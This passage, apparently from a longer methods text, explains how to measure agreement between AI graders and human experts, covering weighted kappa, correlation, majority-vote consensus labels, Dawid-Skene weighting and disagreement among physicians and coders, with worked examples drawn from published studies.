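Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores are for. In another of Warrens's tables, two raters agree exactly on 20 of 30 items, but quadratic kappa is 0. They mostly agree on which items belong in the middle, but when both choose an extreme, they are as likely to choose opposite ends as the same end. Quadratic kappa correctly reflects that they can't tell low items from high ones, but it doesn't reflect their agreement on the middle ones.

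Linear weights are a reasonable default when people will act on individual scores, and quadratic weights make sense when large errors are much worse than small ones. The formula also allows custom weights. A medical study could, for example, penalize passing a dangerous answer more than failing a safe one.

### Concordance and the intraclass correlation

Quadratic weighted kappa can also be written in terms of means and variances, which shows what lowers it. Let x be the expert's scores and y the grader's. Their average squared difference is

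var x + var y + (mean x − mean y)² − 2 cov(x, y)

The covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the raters scored blindly, the covariance would be zero and the other terms would stay the same, so the expected disagreement is the sum of the first three terms. Dividing the observed disagreement by the expected and subtracting the result from 1 gives

κ_q = 2 cov(x, y) / (var x + var y + (mean x − mean y)²)

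This is exactly the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for checking whether two measurements of the same thing agree. (The two are identical if the variances and covariance are averages over all n items, without the common n − 1 correction.)

The formula also links quadratic kappa to the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters. Halving the numerator and denominator leaves the covariance in the numerator, which estimates the variation between items. The denominator is then the total variation, including any difference in leniency between the raters. Warrens cites Fleiss and Cohen (1973) and Schuster (2004) for this interpretation.

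The intraclass correlation has several versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference in leniency as error and is nearly the same as quadratic kappa, except in small samples. The consistency version leaves out the difference in means, so a grader that is always too generous by the same amount does not get a lower coefficient. Researchers who report an "ICC" should say which version they used.

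### Why correlation is not enough

Pearson's correlation, which many studies of AI graders report, penalizes disagreement even less. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the grader's scores are an increasing linear function of the expert's, so differences in leniency or spread do not lower it.

Suppose experts use levels 1 to 4 equally often on a five-point scale, and a grader always scores one point higher. The correlation is 1, although the grader never matches the experts' score. The two variances and the covariance are all 1.25, and the means differ by 1, so quadratic kappa is 2.5 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1) = 0.71. That is above the 0.70 often required of essay-scoring software. Linear kappa is 0.33 and plain kappa is −0.23. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances, which pools the two raters' scores, is about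 0.67 in a large sample.

Quadratic kappa penalises a constant error relative to the spread of the scores. A one-point shift lowers kappa by 0.29 here because the scores vary little. If the experts used levels 1 to 9 of a ten-point scale equally often, the same shift would lower it by only 0.07, even though the grader would still get every score wrong.

A difference in spread has a similar effect. Suppose an expert gives equal numbers of 1s, 3s and 5s, and a grader that avoids extremes scores those answers 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The correlation is again 1 and the means are equal, but quadratic kappa is 0.80 and only a third of the scores match.

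*Judge's Verdict* examined how far correlation and agreement diverge in practice. The researchers had 54 AI graders compare 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three experts scored each answer as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six of the graders had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those 36 also had an average kappa with the experts that was within or above the range of kappas between experts. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82, but its kappa with the experts was 0.73, compared with 0.80 between experts. The researchers conclude that correlation alone is not enough to validate a grader.

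That conclusion is right in principle, but the results are weak evidence for it. A correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same graders as the kappa test, since the 27 that passed all had correlations of at least 0.826 and the nine that failed had correlations of 0.823 or less. The two measures diverge more among the weaker graders. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B and Nemotron Mini 4B had almost identical correlations (0.670 and 0.671) but kappas of 0.53 and 0.62.

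*Judge's Verdict* is also unclear about its kappas. Its formula is unweighted, so "wrong" against "partly right" would count as much as "wrong" against "right". But the experts' average of 0.801 is very close to their quadratic weighted Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, and an unweighted value would usually be noticeably lower, so the researchers may have used weights. The range of kappas for passing graders also differs between the results table (0.753 to 0.813) and the text (0.781 to 0.816).

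### The spread of scores and the number of levels

Like plain kappa, weighted kappa depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose a grader matches an expert on 80% of items, is one level off on the rest, and uses each level as often as the expert does. If the expert uses all five levels of a five-point scale equally, quadratic kappa is 0.95. If the expert gives only 3s and 4s, in equal numbers, it is 0.60. The errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they are larger relative to the differences between the items.

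*Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) showed that quadratic kappa tends to increase with the number of levels on the scale, because more levels usually mean more spread in the ratings. If two raters agree on 80% of items, differ by one level on the rest, and use all levels equally, quadratic kappa is 0.85 on a three-level scale, 0.92 on a four-level scale and 0.99 on a ten-level scale. Adding a level that neither rater uses doesn't change kappa.

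Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, use three essays to show how the spread of scores affects quadratic kappa. Two raters give the first essay 1 and 2, give the second 2 and 1, and agree on the third. Quadratic kappa is 0.50 if both give the third essay a 3, and just over 0.78 if both give it a 4.

They also trained conventional scoring programs on a public collection of student essays, each scored by two people. For each of six essay prompts, they tried combining the two human scores by taking the higher one, the mean or the sum. The sum always gave the highest quadratic kappa. On one prompt, quadratic kappa was 0.68 with the higher score or the mean and 0.70 with the sum, which moved the program from failing to passing the usual threshold. Summing the scores makes the scale longer and exact matches rarer, so plain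 kappa fell sharply. Linear kappa changed much less.

Doewes and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger scale. But doubling every score doesn't change quadratic kappa, so the scale alone cannot explain why the sum did better than the mean. Rounding is a more likely explanation. Scores of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but their mean of 3.5 has to be rounded to 3 or 4 on a whole-number scale, which loses information.

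Weighting does not prevent the prevalence paradox either. In another of their examples, two raters score 1,000 essays and nearly all the scores are 9. The raters disagree on only four essays, but quadratic kappa is 0.49 because nearly all the variation in the scores comes from five essays, including those four.

The second-language essays that Wang and colleagues studied show what happens when real scores are close together. Experts scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students, and three language models from 2024 scored the same essays. Most scores were near 7 out of 10. The table compares the three experts who scored the most essays, labelled B, C and F, with each other, and expert F with Llama 3, which saw one criterion at a time:

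| Raters | Within one point | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experts B and C | 74% | 0.41 |
| Experts C and F | 65% | 0.30 |
| Experts B and F | 79% | 0.25 |
| Expert F and Llama 3 | 88% | 0.18 |

Llama 3 was within one point of expert F more often than any two experts were of each other, but its weighted kappa with expert F was lower than the experts' with each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can score approximately like humans. They rely mainly on the share of scores within one point, because kappa can be misleading when scores are this concentrated.

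The share of scores within one point is weak evidence for that conclusion. The published means and standard deviations imply that at least about 80% of expert F's scores were 6, 7 or 8, assuming whole-number scores. A program that gave every essay a 7 would therefore be within one point of expert F at least about 80% of the time, but its weighted kappa would be 0. On grammar, Llama 3 was within one point of expert F 91% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.05, so the model hardly distinguished the essays the expert thought were better from the worse ones. On the choice of sources, the weighted kappa was much higher, at 0.50, although the share within one point was only 6 percentage points higher, at 97%.

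The experts' own kappas on the same essays are also low (0.25 to 0.41), partly because the essays were of similar quality. They are a better comparison for the model's 0.18 than kappas from studies whose items vary more.

### What to report alongside weighted kappa

A recent study of teaching chatbots shows why weighted kappa needs exact agreement next to it. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, had 27 middle-school teachers configure chatbots for their classes. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated 58 of the chatbots' replies from 1 to 4 on four criteria: whether the reply answered the message, served the teacher's purpose, followed the teacher's rules and kept to the chosen persona. Over all 232 ratings, the model and the researchers gave the same score 76.7% of the time, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.806. The researchers then revised the rubric and the instructions and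 had the model rate the same replies again:

| Criterion | Exact agreement, before | Weighted kappa, before | Exact agreement, after | Weighted kappa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the message | 86.2% | 0.903 | 86.2% | 0.903 |
| Serves the purpose | 77.6% | 0.888 | 79.3% | 0.910 |
| Follows the rules | 77.6% | 0.759 | 81.0% | 0.833 |
| Keeps to the persona | 65.5% | 0.604 | 84.5% | 0.832 |
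| All ratings | 76.7% | 0.806 | 82.8% | 0.883 |

Before the revision, the model missed the exact score on 13 of 58 replies for purpose and the same number for rules, but weighted kappa was 0.888 for purpose and 0.759 for rules. Either the misses on rules were larger or the scores for rules varied less. A reader would need the share of ratings within one level or the full table of scores to tell which. After the revision, the persona ratings had a higher rate of exact matches than the purpose ratings but a lower weighted kappa.

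The later figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers tuned the rubric on the same replies they used to measure the improvement. They also read the model's scores and explanations for all 232 ratings, so their ratings may not have been fully independent of the model's.

Riahi and colleagues then converted the scores to pass (3 or 4) and fail (1 or 2), so agreement on pass and fail would have been a more direct check than weighted kappa. Weighted kappa penalises confusing a 2 with a 3 as much as confusing a 3 with a 4, but only the first changes the pass or fail result.

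When people will use the scores themselves, weighted kappa is much easier to interpret alongside three simple figures: exact agreement, adjacent agreement (the share of items on which the raters differ by at most one level) and the mean difference (the grader's average minus the expert's). The table below gives these figures for the hypothetical graders in this section and for a program that gives every answer a 2 when the experts use four levels equally often.

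| Grader | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Mean difference | Correlation | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level off on 20% of answers | 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Three levels off on 20% of answers | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always one point too high | 0% | 100% | +1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Avoids the extremes | 33% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gives every answer a 2 | 25% | 75% | −0.5 | undefined | 0 |

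Adjacent agreement is the most lenient of these measures, especially on short scales, where a program that ignores the answers can reach 75%. The mean difference can be zero even for a very poor grader, such as the one that is three levels off. The standard deviation of each rater's scores shows whether a grader avoids extremes and how much variation there was to detect.

These figures also help identify what needs fixing. If a grader has a constant one-point error, a researcher can subtract it from later scores. But another grader could have the same quadratic kappa with no mean difference and the same spread as the expert. That grader is putting some answers in the wrong order, and no adjustment to the scale will correct that.

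## What does merging several experts' ratings by majority vote do?

Kappa and weighted kappa compare two sets of ratings, so when several experts have rated the same items, researchers often compare the AI grader with a consensus label. This changes the meaning of the agreement figure, because a grader can agree with the consensus more often than with any individual expert.

### Ways to build a consensus label

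For categorical ratings, researchers mostly use majority vote, which picks the label that more than half of the experts chose. With two categories and an odd number of experts, one label always gets a majority. An even number of experts can tie, and with three categories, three experts can each choose a different one. The researcher then has to drop the item, pick a label at random, ask another expert or record it as a tie. Dropping ties usually raises the reported agreement because it removes hard items, while random labels lower it.

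For ordinal scores, researchers usually take the median or the mean. If three experts score an answer 1, 4 and 5, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.3. If the lowest score were 3 instead, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise to 4. Both methods can produce a score that no expert gave. If two experts score an answer 2 and 6, the mean and median are both 4, which favors a grader that tends to give middling scores.

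Another method is adjudication, in which a further expert settles the disagreements. Experts can also settle them by discussion, as four annotators did when Chen and colleagues checked medical summaries for false statements. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a confident colleague can talk the others out of a correct rating, so the ratings from before the discussion are worth keeping.

A strict rule accepts a label only if all the experts agree. This gives the most reliable labels but leaves disputed items unlabeled.

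### What a two-to-one vote hides

Suppose again that three experts are each right on 80% of items and make independent errors, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so they are unanimous on 52% and split two to one on the other 48%.

| Vote | Share of items | Majority label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three to zero | 52% | 98.5% |
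| Two to one | 48% | 80% |
| All items | 100% | 89.6% |

A two-to-one label is no more accurate than one expert's label, because two of the three votes cancel out. After merging, it looks the same as a unanimous label that is almost certainly correct. Publishing the vote counts with the labels lets readers tell the two apart.

A strict rule would keep only the unanimous items. A grader that is right 80% of the time would match 79% of those labels, but only 68% of the labels decided by a two-to-one vote. Its agreement with the labels depends partly on how many disputed items the researcher keeps. The gap between unanimous and disputed items is often larger in practice, because items that divide experts tend to be hard for the grader too.

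Adjudication can produce the same labels as a vote with fewer ratings. If a third expert rates only the items on which the first two disagree, without seeing their labels, each item gets the label that a majority of the three would have given it. This takes 2.32 ratings per item on average instead of three. If the adjudicator is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 89.6% to 92.8%.

These figures depend on the experts making independent errors. If two of the three always agreed, the third could never change the result, and the majority label would be only as accurate as one expert. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one of the study's authors and two independent clinicians judged whether 50 AI responses were appropriate. The author and one of the clinicians agreed so closely that the majority label mostly followed the author. The researchers therefore treated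 the majority label as secondary and compared the AI graders with each clinician separately. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, which a comparison with the majority label alone could have obscured.

### Two unfair comparisons and a fair one

If an AI grader is also right on 80% of items and makes its errors independently of the experts, it is as accurate as each expert, so a fair comparison should show no difference.

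Two raters of this quality agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The grader agrees with the majority label on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%. An expert whose own vote counts toward the majority label disagrees with it only when both colleagues vote the other way. This happens on 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 16% of items, so the expert agrees with the label on 84%.

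| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68.0% | 0.36 |
| Grader with one expert | 68.0% | 0.36 |
| Grader with the majority of three | 73.8% | 0.48 |
| Expert with a majority that includes the expert's own vote | 84.0% | 0.68 |

Many papers compare the grader's 73.8% agreement with the majority to the 68% agreement between experts, which makes the grader look better than the experts. A grader that was right only 73% of the time would still agree with the majority 68% of the time, so it would seem to match the experts even though it made a third more errors than they did.

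Comparing the 73.8% with the experts' 84% has the opposite effect, by making the grader look worse than it is. The experts' figure is high because each expert's own rating helped decide the label. A grader would have to be correct about 93% of the time to reach 84%.

For a fair comparison, the researcher leaves one expert out of the reference, compares both that expert and the grader with the remaining experts, then repeats this for each expert and averages the results. With three experts, the remaining two sometimes disagree. The grader and the held-out expert both score 68% if a coin toss settles these ties, and both score 76.5% if the researcher drops the tied items. Four experts are more convenient, because leaving one out gives a panel of three.

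Another fair option is to skip the merging and compare the grader's average agreement with individual experts to the average agreement between pairs of experts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) do this for models and human coders of political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

A grader's agreement with a majority label also depends on the size of the panel. The grader in this example would agree with the majority label from five experts on 76.5% of items and with the majority label from seven on 78.0%. Two studies with different panel sizes can therefore report different agreement for equally good graders.

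How much merging raises a grader's measured agreement depends on whether the experts find the same items hard. Suppose all the raters are always right on half of the items and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but two experts now agree on 76% of items, and the grader agrees with the majority on only slightly more, 76.5%. An expert agrees with a majority that includes their own vote on 88% of items, so comparing the grader's agreement with that figure is still unfair. Real experts are probably somewhere between the two examples, so a researcher can't correct for merging by subtracting a fixed number of points.

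*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a fair comparison. Seven physicians judged whether AI-written hospital discharge summaries contained certain key facts. The researchers compared a panel of ten AI graders with the majority vote of all seven physicians, and each physician with the majority vote of the other six. For summaries from a system built on GPT-4o, the AI panel's kappa was 0.81 and the physicians' average was 0.67. For a system built on DeepSeek-R1, the AI panel's kappa was 0.75, which was 0.02 above the physicians' average.

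The AI panel had a slight advantage because a majority vote of seven is a more accurate reference than a majority vote of six, which can tie. If the physicians made independent errors and had a kappa of about 0.67, the items were balanced, and ties were broken by coin toss, this advantage would be roughly 0.02. That is as large as the AI panel's whole lead on the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, but only a small part of its lead on the GPT-4o summaries.

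The same approach works for scores. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, three legal experts scored 50 answers. The researchers held out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or the AI grader came closer to the mean of the other two. The grader, which combined several models, was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. The comparison is fair because both had the same target. The grader therefore predicts the average expert score better than one expert does. Part of that advantage may come from cautious scoring, because combining several models removes extreme scores, which helps in getting close to a mean.

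### When graders seem to agree with experts more than experts do

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 replies to people who write about their problems on Reddit. Two AI graders scored about 9,000 replies for three behaviours: "Soothe" (offering comfort and reassurance), "Reframe" (offering another way to see the situation) and "Endorse" (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame).

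To check the graders, two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies. The researchers averaged the two experts' scores and compared each grader with the average. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappas:

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with the experts' mean | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
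| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' mean | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Chi and colleagues warn against concluding from the Endorse figures that both graders do much better than the experts. Averaging the experts' ratings removes some of each expert's quirks, so a grader can agree with the mean more than the experts agree with each other.

If the grader and both experts have the same average score and the same spread, the grader's kappa with the experts' mean is 4 / (3 + r) times its average kappa with a single expert, where r is the kappa between the experts. Merging therefore raises the grader's kappa more when r is low. On Endorse, r is 0.40 and the factor is 1.18, so the graders' kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 correspond to about 0.54 and 0.55 with a single expert. The same correction gives 0.64 and 0.68 on Soothe, and 0.65 and 0.60 on Reframe.

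After this correction, both graders agree with a single expert less than the experts agree with each other on Soothe and Reframe, but more on Endorse. The Endorse result is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The choice of replies may also have helped the graders, since the researchers selected replies to cover the full range of Qwen's Endorse scores, which spreads out Qwen's scores more than the experts'. The study supports using the graders to measure these behaviours across thousands of replies, but it doesn't show that they recognise endorsement better than trained counsellors do.

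In the study, 94 members of the public also rated replies, with about three people rating each reply. Individual raters hardly agreed with each other on Endorse, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08. Yet the mean of their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.41 with the experts' mean. Averaging can produce a usable signal from very noisy raters, so good agreement between two averages is little evidence of how reliable the individual raters are.

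For one analysis, Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present only if both experts had marked it. A majority of the public raters noticed 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that met this standard. This figure leaves out the instances that only one expert marked, which are probably harder to notice.

### A grader that matched some expert 83% of the time

Li and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4, grading medical summaries, matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The original study shows that neither figure is as informative as it looks.

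Four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, each choosing the better summary or declaring a tie. They were unanimous on about 19% of the pairs. On the rest, the experts gave at least two of the three possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have matched at least one expert on 60% or more of all pairs (0.19 × 1/3 + 0.81 × 2/3). GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83%, so its lead over random guessing is much smaller than it looks from the 83% alone.

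A majority vote can also produce a label that no expert chose. When two experts preferred one summary and two preferred the other, the vote produced a tie. In 12 of these cases GPT-4 also answered "tie", which matched the consensus but none of the experts. Overall, the consensus was a tie on 48% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "tie" would have matched it only slightly less often than GPT-4 did.

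For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues also left out each expert in turn and used the majority vote of the other three as the reference. On average, GPT-4 agreed with that reference on 47.0% of pairs, and the held-out experts did on 45.1%. (The paper also gives 47.38% for the experts, but the four values in its table average 45.10%.) GPT-4 did better than two of the experts and worse than the other two.

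So GPT-4 was about as good as one of these experts at predicting what the others would prefer. This is a low standard because the experts agreed little with one another, with an average kappa between 0.04 and 0.24 on the five sets of summaries. Holding out an expert makes the comparison fair but doesn't make the experts' labels reliable. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models can supplement expert judgement but should not replace it.

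### Weighting experts by their error rates

A majority vote counts every expert equally, even if one of them makes far more mistakes than the others. Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates each expert's error rates and weights the votes accordingly. It needs no answer key, because it estimates the error rates and the correct labels together. For pass/fail labels, it works as follows:

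1. Take the majority labels as a provisional answer key.
2. For each expert, estimate how often they pass answers that the key marks as good and how often they pass answers that it marks as bad. Also estimate what share of all answers is good.
3. Use these rates to calculate, for each answer, the probability that it is good given the experts' votes.
4. Replace the provisional key with these probabilities and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

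Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization. Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the answers are good. Experts A and B are lenient and pass 90% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. Expert C is strict and passes 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. A and B pass an answer, and C fails it. The two possibilities have these probabilities:

- The answer is good and gets these votes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.081
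- The answer is bad and gets these votes: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.119

The probability that the answer is bad is 0.119 / (0.081 + 0.119), or about 59%. The majority vote would pass the answer, but the model fails it because a pass from a lenient expert is weak evidence. The probability also shows that the model's label is doubtful, which a majority label would not show.

If an expert is equally accurate on good and bad answers, their vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, note that when the raters' errors are independent and the weights are correct, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate.

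The model does better than a plain vote when the experts differ a lot in quality. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best expert alone. The weighted vote always follows that expert, so it is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 75% of the time, their combined weight equals the best expert's. Above 75%, they can together outvote the best expert, and the weighted vote gives the same labels as the plain vote on balanced items.

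The model also needs at least three experts for pass/fail labels, unless the researcher adds further assumptions. When only two experts disagree, you can't tell from their votes which one is wrong, so the model could not have helped with the two counsellors in the emotional-support study. Each expert also has to rate enough good and bad answers for the error rates to be reliable. With only a few dozen items, a plain majority vote may be safer.

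Shared errors are a more serious problem, because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If two of three experts trained together and always make the same mistakes, their shared label always wins the first vote, and the model attributes every disagreement to the third expert. If each expert is right 80% of the time, it would estimate the pair's accuracy at 100% and the third expert's at 68%. In a paper mainly about AI graders, Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three raters in which a method that assumes independence assigns near-certain probability to the wrong label, even with each rater's correct error rates. In the study where one clinician nearly always agreed with the author, Dawid and Skene's model would probably have given those two even more influence than the majority vote did.

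## What if experts disagree because more than one rating is defensible?

Experts can disagree about an item without any of them being wrong. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model don't allow for this, because both treat one label per item as correct and any other label as a mistake. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with back pain to rest, take painkillers and see a doctor if the pain lasts two weeks. One physician rates the reply "safe". Another rates it "unsafe" because it leaves out the warning signs that call for an immediate visit. Both ratings are defensible, and a third physician's vote would break the tie without showing that either colleague was wrong.

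### Slips, unclear instructions and open items

Some disagreements are mistakes that an expert would probably correct on a second look, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. A majority vote removes many of these errors. Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. If a criterion is "mentions the side effects", one expert may accept a single side effect while another expects all the common ones. Clarifying the criterion will change their ratings, though a second look won't. Even with clear instructions, careful experts can reasonably rate some items in more than one way.

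*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items with several valid ratings. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways this can happen. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

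A consensus label hides why experts disagreed. Suppose three answers each get two passes and one fail. The expert who failed the first answer misread it, the criterion for the second was unclear, and both ratings of the third are reasonable. By majority vote, all three are labeled "pass". An AI grader that fails all three is therefore counted as wrong three times, but it is clearly wrong only about the first.

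Adding experts doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement. If 60% of all qualified physicians would pass an answer, the majority label is "pass" 65% of the time with three physicians, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. A larger panel makes the label more stable, but the label still only shows which view is more common, and the 40% who would not pass the answer aren't necessarily wrong.

### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

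In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians judged whether chatbot replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with one criterion. Most cases had judgements from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

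The researchers coded the labels as 0 and 1 and fitted a model that estimates how much the average label varies between physicians and between criteria:

| Source | Share of the variance in labels |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is small, so differences in strictness explain very little. The criteria's share is larger because replies meet some criteria much more often than others. But the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

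Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as disagreement specific to each case. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the case, so some of the remainder reflects differences between good and bad replies, about which the physicians may agree completely. We can roughly correct for this using the disagreement rate. If two physicians differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from disagreement about the same case, and a little over 20% comes from differences between replies under the same criterion.

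That 60% still includes slips, which can't be separated out because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they judge chatbot replies, much of their disagreement may not reflect stable differences of opinion.

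For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the user's message involved:

| Uncertainty in the message | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged (a factor of 1.01). This may be because physicians can agree on how to handle an open medical question, for example by saying that the evidence is mixed. But if a message leaves out the patient's age, each physician may assume a different one.

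Adding the missing details to the messages might therefore reduce disagreement, though perhaps only modestly, because the uncertainty categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. It would also change the test, since a good chatbot should sometimes ask for those details. The comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion physicians were judging. They disagreed most (30.0%) on the group of criteria about seeking context, so some of the difference may come from the criteria.

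### How high can a grader's agreement go?

When two physicians give opposite labels, any grader agrees with exactly one of them. If two physicians label each case and disagree on 22.5% of cases, a grader can match at most 77.5% + 22.5%/2, or about 89%, of the individual labels. The realistic maximum is lower, because some pairs of physicians agree by chance on cases that would divide a larger panel.

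HealthBench reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a grader, and disagreement among the physicians doesn't fully explain that score. A grader that matched every undisputed label would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it labelled the disputed cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the score reflects physician disagreement more than a weakness of the model, and they are right that GPT-4.1 does about as well as a physician. Two physicians compared with each other would have a macro-F1 of about 0.68 at these label frequencies.

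A grader that agrees with the majority can exceed the physicians' agreement with one another, so that agreement is not an upper limit either. Reporting agreement separately for undisputed cases helps. With two physicians per case, every grader scores exactly 50% on the disputed ones, so those cases can't show which grader is better.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would divide experts, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Their best model with such features had an AUC of 0.58. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a disputed case above an undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.50.) Models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

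### Texts that divide people also divide models

Disagreement among several AI models may be a better warning sign. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Three human coders and 13 models used the same codebook (written labelling instructions) to label 100 texts per task. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each.

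The researchers then divided the tasks into two groups of seven by how well the three coders agreed. The table gives average Krippendorff's alphas, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others:

| Tasks | Coders with one another | Models with coders |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Less reliable | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with people less on the tasks where people agreed less with one another. But alpha can be low even when the texts aren't ambiguous. On one task about commercial issues, coders agreed on 90% of texts but alpha was only 0.37, partly because few texts had the label. When coders labeled emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, they agreed on 53% of texts and alpha was −0.02, so their agreement was no better than chance.

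Nakamura and colleagues held out one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed on each text. When those two agreed, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of texts in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the less reliable ones. When they disagreed, the figures fell to 66% and 65%.

Random slips by the coders can't easily explain this drop. If one of two coders had clicked the wrong button, the models should have matched the held-out coder about as often as usual. The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. In the more reliable tasks, two models drawn at random gave different labels 7.5% of the time on texts where all three coders agreed and 25% of the time on texts where the coders disagreed.

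The pattern doesn't prove that several labels were defensible, since a difficult text with one correct label could also divide people and models. A small test with subject specialists makes that explanation less likely, at least for two of the tasks. Two specialists for one task and three for the other labelled 20 texts from their task. They agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. If specialist knowledge could settle those texts, the specialists should have agreed more.

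On the texts from these two tasks where the models mostly agreed, crowd workers matched the coders only 66% of the time, while the models matched them 96% of the time. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the crowd workers' disagreement on such easy texts, and inattention or a lack of training is more plausible.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models on quality alone. Their study supports a narrower conclusion, because the three coders were the paper's authors, doctoral students trained in political science but not in these particular tasks. They worked without practice rounds or discussion so that they would have the same information as the models. A trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have set a higher standard for the models.

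Further checks suggest that the coders were not unusually poor. For two other studies, the researchers had the original codebooks and each original annotator's labels. The coders' average alpha with one another was 0.51 in one study and 0.55 in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.56 for the original annotators.

### What a clearer codebook can fix

One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether advice given to US leaders during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's domestic politics. The coders' alpha was only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Agreement between the coders and most of the recent models also rose, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64.

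Unclear instructions had therefore caused much of the original disagreement. The coders' improvement may be somewhat inflated, because they had seen the texts before and had written the new rules. The models' improvement is more reliable evidence, since the models got only the revised codebook. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer codebook, so a revision that helps people can still be too complicated for a weak grader.

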